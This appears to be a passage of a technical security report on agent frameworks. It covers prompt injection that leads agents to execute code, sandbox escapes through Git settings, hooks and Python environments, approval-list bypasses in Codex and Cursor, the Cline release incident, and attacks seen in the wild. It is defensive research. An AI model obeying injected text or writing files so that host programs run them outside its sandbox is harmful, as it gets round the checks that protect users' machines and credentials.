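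Moving a check into the orchestrator helps only if the orchestrator verifies what it reads. ADK had a flaw of this kind, rated critical in OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026). The toolkit can require confirmation before it runs a tool, and it looks for that confirmation in the session's history. An attacker who could insert events into the history could forge a confirmation. ADK didn't check that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed confirmation or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. The attacker didn't need to manipulate a model, because the orchestrator accepted the forged entry as permission. Google fixed the flaw in version 2.5.0.

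## What goes wrong when the orchestrator runs what the model writes?

The forged confirmation in Google's toolkit worked because the orchestrator trusted an entry in its own session history. Orchestrators can also wrongly trust the model's reply, and the damage is greatest when they run part of that reply as code. Some do this by design, such as coding agents, which have to run programs to test them, and their developers usually provide a sandbox. In other cases, the developer expects the model to supply a plain value, such as the name of a city, but the orchestrator inserts that value into a line of code and runs it on the host. There is no sandbox because the developer didn't expect the value to contain code.

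NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* argues that filtering model-written code is not enough and that developers need strict controls on how and where it runs. This advice only helps developers who know they are running model-written code.

### A city name that Python ran

*When prompts become shells* (Microsoft, May 2026) describes CVE-2026-26030, a flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. Its example is a small agent that finds hotels. The agent's developer puts hotel records in the framework's in-memory store and gives the model a search tool with a field for the city. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the tool with the value "Paris". The tool filters out hotels in other cities, then compares the remaining records with the request.

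The fault was in the filter that compared each hotel's city with the model's value. The framework wrote the comparison as a short Python expression, with the value between quotation marks, and passed that text to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. "Paris" causes no trouble, but the apostrophe in "L'Aquila", an Italian city, would end the quotation early and break the expression, much as "Tom & Jerry" caused trouble in the earlier example. An attacker's value could end the quotation in the same way and continue with working code.

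Suppose the agent retrieves a hotel review that contains the attacker's text. The orchestrator adds the review to the prompt, and the model copies part of it into the city field of a search request. The orchestrator parses the request correctly and accepts it, because the tool is permitted and the city field contains text, as expected. The search tool builds its expression from that text, and Python runs the attacker's code in the agent's process, with access to whatever that process can reach.

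In Microsoft's demonstration, a malicious prompt rather than a retrieved review opened the calculator on the machine that ran the agent. The attack requires only that an outsider can influence the agent's inputs and that the search tool uses the in-memory store with its default settings. Microsoft doesn't report how often a model would copy the attacker's text.

The framework's developers foresaw that a filter might contain hostile code. They allowed only one kind of expression, rejected any that contained a name on a blocklist of dangerous names, and removed Python's built-in functions before running the filter. Microsoft's researchers got past all three precautions with code that fitted inside the permitted kind of expression, used names missing from the blocklist, and reached the functions it needed without the built-in ones. Microsoft calls such blocklists inherently fragile in a language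 as flexible as Python.

The fix mostly replaces the blocklist with allowlists. A filter can now contain only approved constructs, such as comparisons and simple logic. It can call only approved functions and refer by name only to the record it is testing. A blocklist of dangerous attributes remains as an extra layer.

The flaw affects versions of the Python package before 1.39.4. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives it the maximum severity score of 10, while Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* lists 9.9. Microsoft released the fix on 10 February 2026, nine days before the public record appeared. The American cybersecurity agency CISA noted no known exploitation at that time. Because upgrading doesn't reveal earlier attacks, Microsoft also advises owners to check whether the agent's process started any unexpected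 programs while it was vulnerable.

### The same mistake since 2023

LangChain, a popular open-source library for building applications with language models, had a similar flaw in early 2023. One of its components answered maths questions by having a model write Python code, which LangChain then ran. The developers meant LangChain to run this code, but it did so without a sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, the component relied on the naive assumption that a prompt about maths would produce only code about maths. A user could ask the model to repeat other code exactly, and LangChain would then run it.

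Someone reported the problem publicly on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) lists versions up to 0.0.131 as affected. NVIDIA says version 0.0.141 fixed the exploit its team found.

By July, the maths component was using numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions rather than general Python code. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that numexpr passed its input to `eval` without properly cleaning it. A developer could therefore remove every direct call to `eval` and still reach it through a library. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-162* (2023) gives 0.0.308 as the first fixed version of LangChain.

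At the end of July, LangChain moved all the components that had received CVEs out of its main library and into a separate experimental package (LangChain, 2023). This made the risk easier to see but didn't make the components safe. Safety's *langchain-experimental* lists a later flaw that bypassed an earlier fix, and another in which a symbolic maths component reached `eval` through a different library.

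In October 2024, Liu, Deng and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic search for such flaws, *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts from functions that run code and works backwards through a framework's source to check whether a user's input can reach them. The researchers then checked the results by hand. They list 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. Nineteen of the vulnerabilities allowed code execution, and one allowed reading and writing files. Developers confirmed 17, and 13 received CVEs. An attacker could trigger three of the 20 without a prompt, using a file or a direct request.

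The team also tested 51 applications that seemed likely to use vulnerable components, and successfully attacked 17. Sixteen allowed code execution and one allowed SQL injection. In 14 cases, the attacker could gain lasting control of the server. Because the researchers chose applications that seemed likely to be vulnerable, the results don't show how common the problem was among all applications. Many of the failed attacks weren't evidence of good security either, since 13 applications malfunctioned and 10 couldn't run code at all. Only two applications resisted because of protections around code execution.

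PandasAI, a tool for asking questions about data tables, had built-in restrictions on generated code, but Liu, Deng and colleagues bypassed them. In February 2025, Cullen (2025) reported for CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, that versions up to 2.4.3 still implicitly trusted the code the agent generated. The developers responded by adding configurable security levels and a separate sandbox.

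*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and found 41 that depended on something a model did. In 20 of the 41, software ran model-generated code or expressions, and in another 7 it ran model-generated database queries. One flaw was in Langroid, another agent framework, which evaluated a model-written expression much as Semantic Kernel did. Just over half of the 41 were critical, a larger share than in the other groups the researchers compared.

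The underlying programming errors are familiar. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds that code injection is the most frequent weakness in 295 GitHub security advisories, and identifies none specific to language models. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' results, because hostile text that passes through a model can exploit an old kind of error.

### Why a safe command may not be safe

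Codex CLI is designed to run commands and has a sandbox for them, but it came with a list of "safe" commands that ran outside the sandbox without the user's approval. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5* (Fogel, 2026) reports that Codex checked only a command's name against the list and ignored its arguments.

The list included a command from Git, a program many developers use to track changes to their code. The command normally displays information about a past change, but certain options let it write text of the caller's choice to a file. In Fogel's demonstration, a user asked Codex to help write a list of changes and pointed it to outside documentation that contained hidden instructions. Codex followed them and used the Git command to overwrite the project's Git settings. Those settings can make Git start another program, so the next time the user compared versions of a file, Git opened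 the calculator.

In the same demonstration, Codex asked for approval before running a program that downloads files. The approval system worked, but the Git command never reached it.

A command's name identifies a program or one of its functions, but many programs can read or write files, or start other programs, depending on their options. Even checking the arguments may not be enough: the command that finally opened the calculator was an ordinary request to compare files, and was dangerous only because the settings had changed. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that a policy also take into account the arguments, the folder, the configuration and the possible side effects.

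Bugcrowd, which screened the report for OpenAI, couldn't reproduce the attack at first because the model refused to follow the hidden instructions. Fogel replied that a refusal isn't a security control, since the same model may comply on another attempt. That is a good reason to fix the list, although Fogel doesn't report how often Codex complied. OpenAI rated the flaw's severity at 8.6 and fixed it in version 0.95.0 on 4 February 2026, four weeks after the report.

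According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, Codex now checks a Git command's arguments and any settings supplied with it, and asks for approval unless the command only reads. The entry also lists options in other approved Git commands that could write files or start programs.

A checker that reads a command's arguments can still misread them. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed another flaw, recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026). Codex's checker interpreted a special marker differently from PowerShell, a Microsoft command interpreter, so it wrongly classified some PowerShell commands as safe. If a user opened a hostile repository and Codex followed the instructions in it, a Git command could again write a file without approval.

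### What each remedy leaves open

Passing arguments as a list stops a shell from reading data as part of a command. This would have protected the PC from AppAgent's typing command. It is also a suitable fix for a separate Codex flaw, described in TechNadu's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Credentials via Command Injection*, in which an attacker could hide shell characters in the name of a code branch. But the program that receives the list still interprets each argument. Fogel's attack needed no shell characters because it used Git's own option to write a file. The defense also doesn't apply to the Semantic Kernel flaw, which didn't involve a shell.

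A small fixed grammar limits what the model can express. A calculator might accept numbers, brackets and four operators, and reject everything else. This is safer than a blocklist because a developer who forgets something usually blocks a harmless request instead of allowing a dangerous one. Semantic Kernel's fix takes this approach. The approach can fail if the code that checks the text and the code that runs it interpret it differently, as happened in the PowerShell case. It can also fail if the grammar allows more than it appears to, as numexpr's did.

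Both problems go away if the orchestrator never evaluates the model's output as code. A hotel search can use code written in advance to compare each record's city with the value the model supplies, so an apostrophe in that value is treated as text. This is the best choice wherever the task has a known form. It isn't an option for a tool such as PandasAI, which is useful because it can write new code for questions its developers didn't anticipate.

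Making a feature safe without breaking it can be hard. Ma and colleagues had AI agents, using models including GPT-5.2-Codex, try to repair the flaws in their collection. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of whether the software still worked, but not both.

If an application has to evaluate model-written code, developers can move the evaluation off the host. Auto-GPT, an early agent, ran its Python code in Docker containers, and LLMSmith found no exploitable flaw in the version it tested. For coding agents, NVIDIA recommends virtual machines and keeping secrets out of the agent's reach. The code can still misuse whatever is inside the sandbox, and its output has to return to the host. A second Semantic Kernel flaw in Microsoft's post, CVE-2026-25592, let a model choose where on the host to save a file from a sandbox.

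Liu, Deng and colleagues found applications that ran generated code in the user's browser instead of on the server. They say this fundamentally solves the problem, but that it makes loading slow and leaves fewer libraries available. It protects the server from a malicious user, the attacker in their tests. But if the hostile text comes from a stranger's document, the code runs in an innocent user's browser, where it may be able to reach data the application has loaded.

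None of these remedies can detect a valid call made for the wrong reason. Suppose the hotel agent can also make bookings, and a review causes the model to book the reviewer's hotel. The booking tool receives a real hotel, a valid date and the user's own payment details. No field contains code, the request looks the same as one the user wanted, and the tool does what its developer intended.

In 2023, NVIDIA advised limiting each call to the lowest privilege held by anyone who contributed text to the prompt, much like the rule that David C quotes. This has the same drawback, because once the hotel agent had read a stranger's review, it couldn't make even a booking that the user had asked for.

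## How do copied and shared files carry control out of a sandbox?

A sandbox keeps an agent's code away from the host, but its user usually wants something back, such as a chart or an edited program. If the transfer is unsafe, the sandbox can influence where on the host the returned file is saved. Checking file paths makes transfers safer, but a file saved in the right folder can still do harm if a trusted program on the host later runs it. Four of the seven findings that Pillar Security published in July 2026 involved this second problem.

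### A download function that the model could call

Semantic Kernel, the Microsoft framework from the hotel example, has a plugin that runs Python code in isolated sandboxes in Microsoft's cloud. Helper functions on the host copy files into and out of these sandboxes. According to Microsoft's account of CVE-2026-25592, the developers accidentally marked the download function as a tool in the .NET version. The orchestrator therefore offered the function to the model, including the argument that sets where on the host to save the file, with no restriction on the location.

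Text that steered the model could make the host save a file anywhere the agent's process could write. In Microsoft's demonstration, Windows ran the saved file the next time the user signed in. The host fetched the file itself, so the sandbox's isolation didn't fail. As in Hardy's story, an outsider chose a location where the host had permission to write.

The upload function had the reverse fault. It accepted any path on the host, so an injected instruction could make the agent copy private files, such as SSH keys, into the sandbox. This fault also affected the Python version of the framework. That probably explains why GCVE's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, lists Python releases before 1.39.3 as affected even though its description mentions only .NET.

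The advisory rates the flaw as critical, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25592* gives it 9.9 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it in February 2026, in version 1.71.0 of the .NET framework. The developers removed the mark that made the download function a tool, and added a check that works out where a path really leads and compares it with a list of permitted folders. Removing the mark is the stronger measure, because injected text can't make the model misuse a function it can't call. The path check protects developers whose own code still calls the function. Microsoft says developers have to turn on the similar protection for uploads.

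For anyone who can't upgrade, *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, suggests a filter that checks the path in every upload or download against an approved list. This filter is a small example of per-call authorization.

### Older copying tools with the same weakness

Long before AI agents, copying tools gave the sending computer too much influence over the result. One example is scp, a common program for copying files between computers, based on a program from 1983. Arch Linux's *CVE-2019-6111* explains that the server chooses which files to send, even when the user requests particular ones. The user's computer rejected file names that led outside the target folder but didn't check that the rest matched the request, so a hostile server could overwrite other files in that folder.

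OpenSSH (2019), the project that maintains scp, added the missing check in version 8.0 but called the protocol "outdated, inflexible and not readily fixed". The check can't be perfect because a user may request files with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any text, and the two computers may match it to different names. The new version can therefore reject files that the user wanted, and OpenSSH provided an option to turn the check off. In *Status of SCP vulnerability*, OpenSSH developer Damien Miller (2019) advised people not to use scp with untrusted servers, though he was wary of breaking the many scripts that depend on it.

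Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, had a security flaw in the copy command of its kubectl program. *Security release of Kubernetes kubectl* (Philips, 2019) explains that when a user copies files from a container, a program inside the container packs them into an archive, and kubectl unpacks the archive on the user's machine. A malicious container's packing program could create an archive that made kubectl write files anywhere the user could.

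The developers had fixed a flaw of this type under a 2018 CVE by removing the parts of a file name that lead outside the chosen folder. That fix didn't cover symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Philips announced a fix for those in March 2019. In June, Smith (2019) announced in *Incomplete fixes for CVE-2019-1002101, kubectl cp potential directory traversal* that someone had found a way around it. Kubernetes' *CVE-2019-11249* records another incomplete fix and advises against using the command with untrusted containers until upgrading. NVD's *CVE-2019-11251* then describes a fifth flaw, which involved combining two links. Cleaning up file names is an unreliable defence because a link can redirect a file to a location that its name doesn't show.

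Docker's copy command had two serious flaws that became public in 2019. The first let a container read and write any file on the host as root by changing a link while Docker was copying (NVD's *CVE-2018-15664*). The attack depended on timing, and a tester quoted in Red Hat's *Bug 1714722 (CVE-2018-15664)* succeeded in about 1% of attempts. According to the same discussion, stopping the container before copying prevents the attack. Docker listed a change for the flaw in version 19.03.0 of its engine but still listed the flaw as a known issue in 19.03.4, advising users to pause the container before copying.

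The other Docker flaw arose from a precaution against links. The Register's *Update Docker* (2019) explains that Docker's copying process treated the container's files as if they were the whole disk, so that no link could lead it to a file on the host. But the process also needed some system libraries, which it loaded from the container. A malicious container could supply its own library, which ran on the host as root. Docker fixed this by loading its own copy of the library. Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-14271* (2019) gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 and says it affected only version 19.03.0. Docker released the fix three days after that version, then improved it in March 2020 for some configurations.

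In all these older cases, a person chose the destination and the hostile side had to get around that choice. In Semantic Kernel, the model could name the destination itself. An agent's developers therefore have to prevent the model from choosing arbitrary locations on the host and ensure that the copying tool enforces the location the host chose.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47155* (2026) describes two flaws in the coding tool Cursor that let its agent write files outside the project folder, one through links and the other by changing the agent's working folder. Intruder's *CVE-2026-50549* gives the link flaw a severity of 9.3. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0.

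### Why a shared folder turns settings into programs

Many sandboxes for coding agents share the host's project folder instead of copying it, so an edit made inside the sandbox appears on the host at once. Docker's sandboxes for agents do this by default. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that an agent can create, change or delete any file in the shared folder without asking.

Besides source code, a software project contains build files, which specify the commands that turn the source into a finished program. Editor settings can define tasks that start when someone opens the project. Git hooks are scripts that Git runs on certain events, such as a commit, and other files control the servers that test new code. Ordinary work on the host triggers all of these, even if the developer never chooses to run them.

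The sandbox lets the agent write a settings file because the file is inside the project, but the editor then carries out the file's instructions with the user's full permissions. The sandbox checks where the agent writes, and the editor checks the file's name and format, but neither checks who wrote it. An agent can write settings right after reading a stranger's text, but Cohen and colleagues point out that these conventions assumed people had written and reviewed them.

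Live sharing also removes the step where someone decides to accept a file. Editors watch the project folder and react to new files automatically, sometimes within moments. Other files have no effect until the developer next opens the project or commits a change. By then, the agent may have stopped and the sandbox may no longer exist. The editor or Git performs the action, so a record of the agent's commands wouldn't include it.

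A program that runs such a file is a confused deputy even in the narrow sense, as Docker's local service is, but it may run the file long after the agent wrote it.

### Pillar's seven findings

Cohen and colleagues tested four coding tools from three vendors: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Their series groups the findings into four failure modes. Some sandboxes blocked only a list of known dangers. Some tools treated project settings as harmless data, although other programs would execute them. One tool approved commands by name, and several let the agent reach a powerful local service.

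| What the agent used | Tool | Failure mode | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS features missing from a blocklist | Antigravity | Incomplete blocklist | Severity lowered; no fix listed |
| Hook settings | Cursor | Settings that act as code | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| A Python environment | Cursor | Settings that act as code | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Git settings | Cursor | Settings that act as code | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
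| Editor tasks | Antigravity | Settings that act as code | Severity lowered; no fix listed |
| A Git command on the approved list | Codex | Approval by command name | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Docker's local service | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Service outside the sandbox | Fixed in Cursor |

Pillar has a commercial interest in these results because it sells software that monitors for such escapes. In November 2026 it announced that Vanta would buy it. However, official records confirm the hook and Python findings, and Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid. The Git settings finding had no CVE when Pillar published it, so Pillar is the main source for its details.

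### Three helpers that ran Cursor's files

Cursor read the hook settings for compatibility with Claude Code, a competing agent from Anthropic that lets a project specify commands to run at set points, such as the end of the agent's turn. Cohen and colleagues found that a sandboxed agent could write these settings itself, and that Cursor would then run the specified command outside the sandbox when the turn ended. They argue that Cursor treated the settings file as part of the project when it should have treated it as a request to run a program.

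NVD's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) lists a severity of 8.5 and confirms that Cursor ran these commands without asking for specific approval. According to the record, the settings could also come from a malicious project, so the agent didn't have to write anything, and an attacker could use the flaw to keep a foothold from one turn to the next.

With Python, the helper was an extension that came with Cursor. Developers often give each project a virtual environment, a folder with the Python program and libraries it uses. When someone opens a project, the extension looks for these environments and runs the Python program in each one to check its version. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 3* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the agent could replace that program, and that the extension then ran the replacement outside the sandbox. In the test, the replacement opened the calculator and changed files in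 the user's home folder.

The extension recognized an environment by its files, whatever the folder's name, so forbidding the agent to write to folders with the usual environment names wouldn't have helped. Lisichkin got the same result with folders whose names suggested cached data and build output. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026), published in August, rates the flaw at 7.7 and limits it to Cursor on macOS with the agent running commands automatically in the sandbox.

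The Git finding shows a similar mistake in an existing protection. Git's settings can name a helper program that Git starts during routine work, so Cursor stopped its agent from changing the usual settings file. But Git lets a project keep those settings in a different place. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 4* (Cohen, 2026) found that the agent could write them there, and that Cursor's own Git extension soon detected the new settings and ran the helper outside the sandbox. Cohen concludes that Cursor had protected a file name instead of the settings themselves.

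GCVE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), published in February, records an earlier Cursor sandbox escape that also involved Git, through its hooks. Intruder lists its severity as 9.9 and says that Cursor fixed it in version 2.5.

### Why Google lowered the severity

Antigravity's file-writing tools already blocked writes outside the project folder. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 7*, notes that they also blocked writes to Git's folder and to several sensitive names among the editor's settings. But the agent could still write a task file that the host later ran automatically.

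Google praised the "exceptional quality" of this report and the one about the macOS blocklist, but lowered the severity of both because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. For the blocklist finding, it explained that an attacker would have to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a project containing an indirect prompt injection. Google had taken a similar position before. Simon Willison reports that Google had listed code execution through prompt injection of Antigravity's browser agent as a known issue it was working on, which made such reports ineligible for a reward.

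Google is right that these attacks have several steps and that the model can refuse at one of them. Pillar's published demonstrations don't show how often it would refuse, because in the hook, Python and Docker tests the researchers gave the agent explicit instructions. They didn't measure how often it would follow the same text in a project's documentation.

But it isn't unusual for a developer to trust a project that turns out to contain hostile text. Coding agents read documentation, bug reports and other people's code all day, and the person using the agent may never see the passage that matters. The Cursor flaws also require a hostile project or a misled agent, and their official scores are 7.7 and 8.5. Those scores can't be compared directly with Google's classification, which uses a different scale. The difficulty of an attack is a good reason to expect fewer attempts, but a weaker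 reason to leave the route open, because a successful attack runs a program with the user's permissions.

### Choosing where to stop the file

Protecting settings files is the simplest remedy, and it works against an agent that writes to the expected place. The Git and Python cases show that it fails when the list of protected names misses a location or format that any helper on the host recognizes, including helpers the user installs later. Cohen suggests that the sandbox follow Git's own rules for finding settings. For Python, Lisichkin suggests either turning off the automatic search or protecting the kinds of file that mark a folder as an environment.

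Protecting more files interferes with the agent's work. A coding agent may have good reasons to create a Python environment or edit a build file. It also has to edit source code, which no list of protected settings can cover, and the developer will eventually run that code, perhaps on the host with full permissions.

Docker recommends that developers treat files from the sandbox like a proposed change from an untrusted contributor, and read them before committing, building or opening the project. It adds that Git's usual list of changes leaves out hooks, so developers have to check those separately. Having the agent work on its own branch makes the review more convenient but isn't a security boundary, because the sandbox still has the whole project.

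The developer has to review the files before any program on the host acts on them, which wasn't possible in Cursor because the editor was already open while the agent worked. The hook ran as soon as the turn ended, and the Git extension ran its helper without waiting for the developer. Docker's advice fits a project that stays closed until the agent has finished.

A disposable copy makes that order possible. The agent gets its own copy of the project, nothing on the host watches it, and the developer takes back only selected changes before deleting the rest. Hooks, Python environments and stray settings then stay behind by default, but the developer no longer sees edits appear live in the editor. The tool that copies the selected files to the host also has to be safe, and the history of kubectl suggests that this is easy to get wrong. Stopping the sandbox first at least prevents it from changing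 files during the copy.

The remaining option is to restrict the programs that read the files. If Cursor had run hooks, the Python search and Git's helper inside the agent's sandbox, the agent would have gained nothing by writing those files, whatever it named them. Cohen and colleagues recommend sandboxing such programs wherever possible. Otherwise, they recommend that the tool ask for approval and show the exact command and the file it came from. They also recommend recording whether the user, the original project or the agent created each file, which is close to what Pillar's product does.

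This addresses the cause more directly than a list of names, because the program that runs a file then has the same access as the one that wrote it. But some helpers need access that the agent shouldn't have. Git, for example, needs a password to publish code. An editor can also restrict only the helpers it starts, not a build command that the developer types in a separate window or a test server that runs the project's settings after the developer uploads them.

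## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Most published attacks on controller machines are demonstrations. Researchers attacked the phone agents, AutoGen Studio (in AutoJack), Semantic Kernel and Cursor on systems they controlled, and usually opened a calculator to show that the attack worked. Monitoring companies have recorded real attempts, many of them against decoys. Confirmed harm to real users is rarer. The closest case is an unauthorized release of the coding tool Cline in February 2026, which probably began with text that an AI agent read.

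### How a bug report could reach Cline's release credentials

Cline is an open-source coding agent developed on GitHub. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a second agent, which used Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports. The security researcher Adnan Khan found a flaw in this setup, which he describes in *Clinejection* (2026). Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening a report. The report's title went straight into the prompt, and the agent could use a shell. Khan tested the attack in a copy of the repository, and Claude ran his program in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many attempts he made.

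The sorting job had few valuable secrets of its own, but it shared a cache of software libraries with the project's other automated jobs. A stranger could plant altered libraries in that cache through a program started by the sorting agent. The job that published Cline's nightly test version would later load them as if they were the project's own, while it held release credentials that could also publish the normal version.

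Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried to reach the company three more times before publishing his findings on 9 February. That day, Cline removed the sorting agent, stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache, and said it had replaced its credentials. An anonymous sender then told Khan that they had Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline assured him that it had revoked every old token, but it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active.

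On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to the official advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (OSV, 2026), the only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated AI agent. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later. The incident didn't affect Cline's extensions for code editors, and the advisory rates the severity as low. Cline now publishes to npm through a system that ties each release to its build process on GitHub.

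Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports an estimate by StepSecurity, a company that monitors software pipelines, of roughly 4,000 downloads. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* gives the figure as roughly 4,000 developer systems, but the number of systems could be lower because one machine can download a package several times and automated builds download packages too.

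### What nobody has confirmed about Cline

Cline has confirmed the stolen token and the unauthorized release, but nobody has confirmed that the thief got the token through the sorting agent. Khan writes only that the attacker "presumably" exploited the same issue, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the method of theft has not been publicly confirmed. The Hacker News (2026) adds that it isn't clear who was responsible or what they wanted.

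The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly job failed in an unusual way that matches the traces left by a tool Khan had published for tampering with such caches. The anonymous message also suggests somebody had the credentials before the release. Khan calls the sorting agent the most obvious path, but says it is unclear whether the tampering began there.

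Some later accounts omit this uncertainty. The Next Web states as fact that a bug report's title let attackers steal the token. The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attributes the attack to a bug hunter who found Khan's test before he published it. Either may be right, but a log showing the sorting agent obeying a hostile report would be much better evidence.

### A bot that succeeded by older methods

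Later that month, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the automated jobs of well-known projects. Its profile described it as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists at least seven targets but gives two different counts of those where the bot ran its own code, at least four and at least six.

The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner from Aqua Security. One of Trivy's automated jobs ran code from an outsider's proposed change while the job had access to the project's secrets, and the bot stole a credential. Aqua Security reported that the attacker used it to make the repository private and delete years of releases. The attack is confirmed, but it did not require an AI agent to read anything.

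The bot also tried prompt injection, and the known attempts failed. At a project called ambient-code, it twice replaced the instruction file for an AI code reviewer that ran on Claude. Claude recognized the attack both times. The reviewer's tools could only read and comment, so it couldn't have changed the code even if the attack had fooled Claude.

The monitoring company Datadog was another target. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes two hostile bug reports aimed at an agent that, like Cline's, used Claude to sort reports. Claude refused both. In another Datadog repository, however, the bot hid a command in a file name, and an ordinary script passed the name to a shell. This was the "Tom & Jerry" mistake, but with no model between the attacker's text and the shell. The bot added a harmless change on a new branch, but the repository's rules kept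 it out of the main code.

### Attempts that monitoring systems recorded

Security companies also set up honeypots, which Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* defines as decoy systems that attract and monitor attackers. Honeypots can show what attackers try, but a successful attack on one has no real victim.

*CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) reports what Clark's employer, Sysdig, observed after the disclosure of a flaw in PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running several agents together. An older server included with the framework had its login turned off by default, so anyone who could reach it could list its agents or start their configured task. GitHub published the advisory at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. At 17:40, 3 hours and 44 minutes later, a scanner was probing for the flaw on systems that Sysdig monitored.

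The scanner requested the list of agents without logging in, which was enough to confirm the flaw. It never tried to start the agents' task. Clark thinks it was checking which servers were vulnerable and recording them for later use. He calls this exploitation, and the scanner did take advantage of the missing login. But the scan doesn't show that anyone took over a real user's server, ran a command or stole data. Owners may still have only a few hours to install a fix before strangers start looking for their servers.

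Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoys running agent software such as LangChain and Flowise. Attackers tried to get the agents to run commands that would contact an outside server, to confirm that the attack had worked. Successful sessions ended with software that mined cryptocurrency. This is the strongest sign that attackers already try to use agents' shells for profit. However, Wiz did not capture the prompts and reconstructed their likely form from the programs that ran. The attackers sent requests directly to exposed agents, so the sessions don't show that text on a web page or a phone could make an agent run such commands.

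Researchers have found hostile text on public web pages too. Google searched a large web archive for injected prompts. The search didn't cover social media, and many matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists pranks, attempts to manipulate search results, and instructions to steal data or delete files. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that Google found few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers weren't yet using published research at scale.

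Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two live websites built to manipulate agents. One was fake documentation for a programming library, with instructions for agents to buy a $3 licence key. Zscaler tested the sites on its own agent with 26 models, and four made the payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's article of the same title. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), the campaigns caused financial losses, but the live sites and test payments don't establish that a real user lost money.

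### What official records show

CISA adds assessments to many CVE records and keeps a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Its findings on agent software differ sharply between products.

| Vulnerability | Software | CISA's finding | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25592 | Semantic Kernel, .NET version | No exploitation | 9 February |
| CVE-2026-26030 | Semantic Kernel, Python version | No exploitation | 20 February |
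| CVE-2025-34291 | Langflow | Exploited | May |
| CVE-2026-42271 | LiteLLM | Exploited | June |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Langflow | Exploited | July |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Langflow | Exploited | August |

Both negative findings date from soon after the flaws were published. CISA assessed the file-transfer flaw three days after publication, according to MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026). It assessed the hotel-search flaw less than 13 hours after MITRE published the record for that flaw. Microsoft didn't describe its demonstrations of either flaw until May, so the findings don't cover what attackers did once those details were public.

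The catalogue entries show that attackers exploited tools for building and running agents, but not that anyone steered a model. GajShield's *CISA Adds Exploited Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One Vulnerabilities to KEV* describes the May entry as a faulty check on where a request came from, the kind of check that also failed in AutoJack. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) covers the July entry. The August flaw could let attackers run code without logging in, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026).

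LiteLLM passes requests to models from many companies and often holds the keys to all of them. Its feature for testing MCP connections ran whatever command the caller supplied. AutoGen Studio had the same kind of flaw. Wiz saw attackers use the LiteLLM flaw on its decoys and says outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine it with another flaw. Direct contact therefore has the best evidence of criminal use of any route, perhaps partly because attackers can scan for exposed servers without having to get a model to follow their instructions.

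### New cases since September 2026

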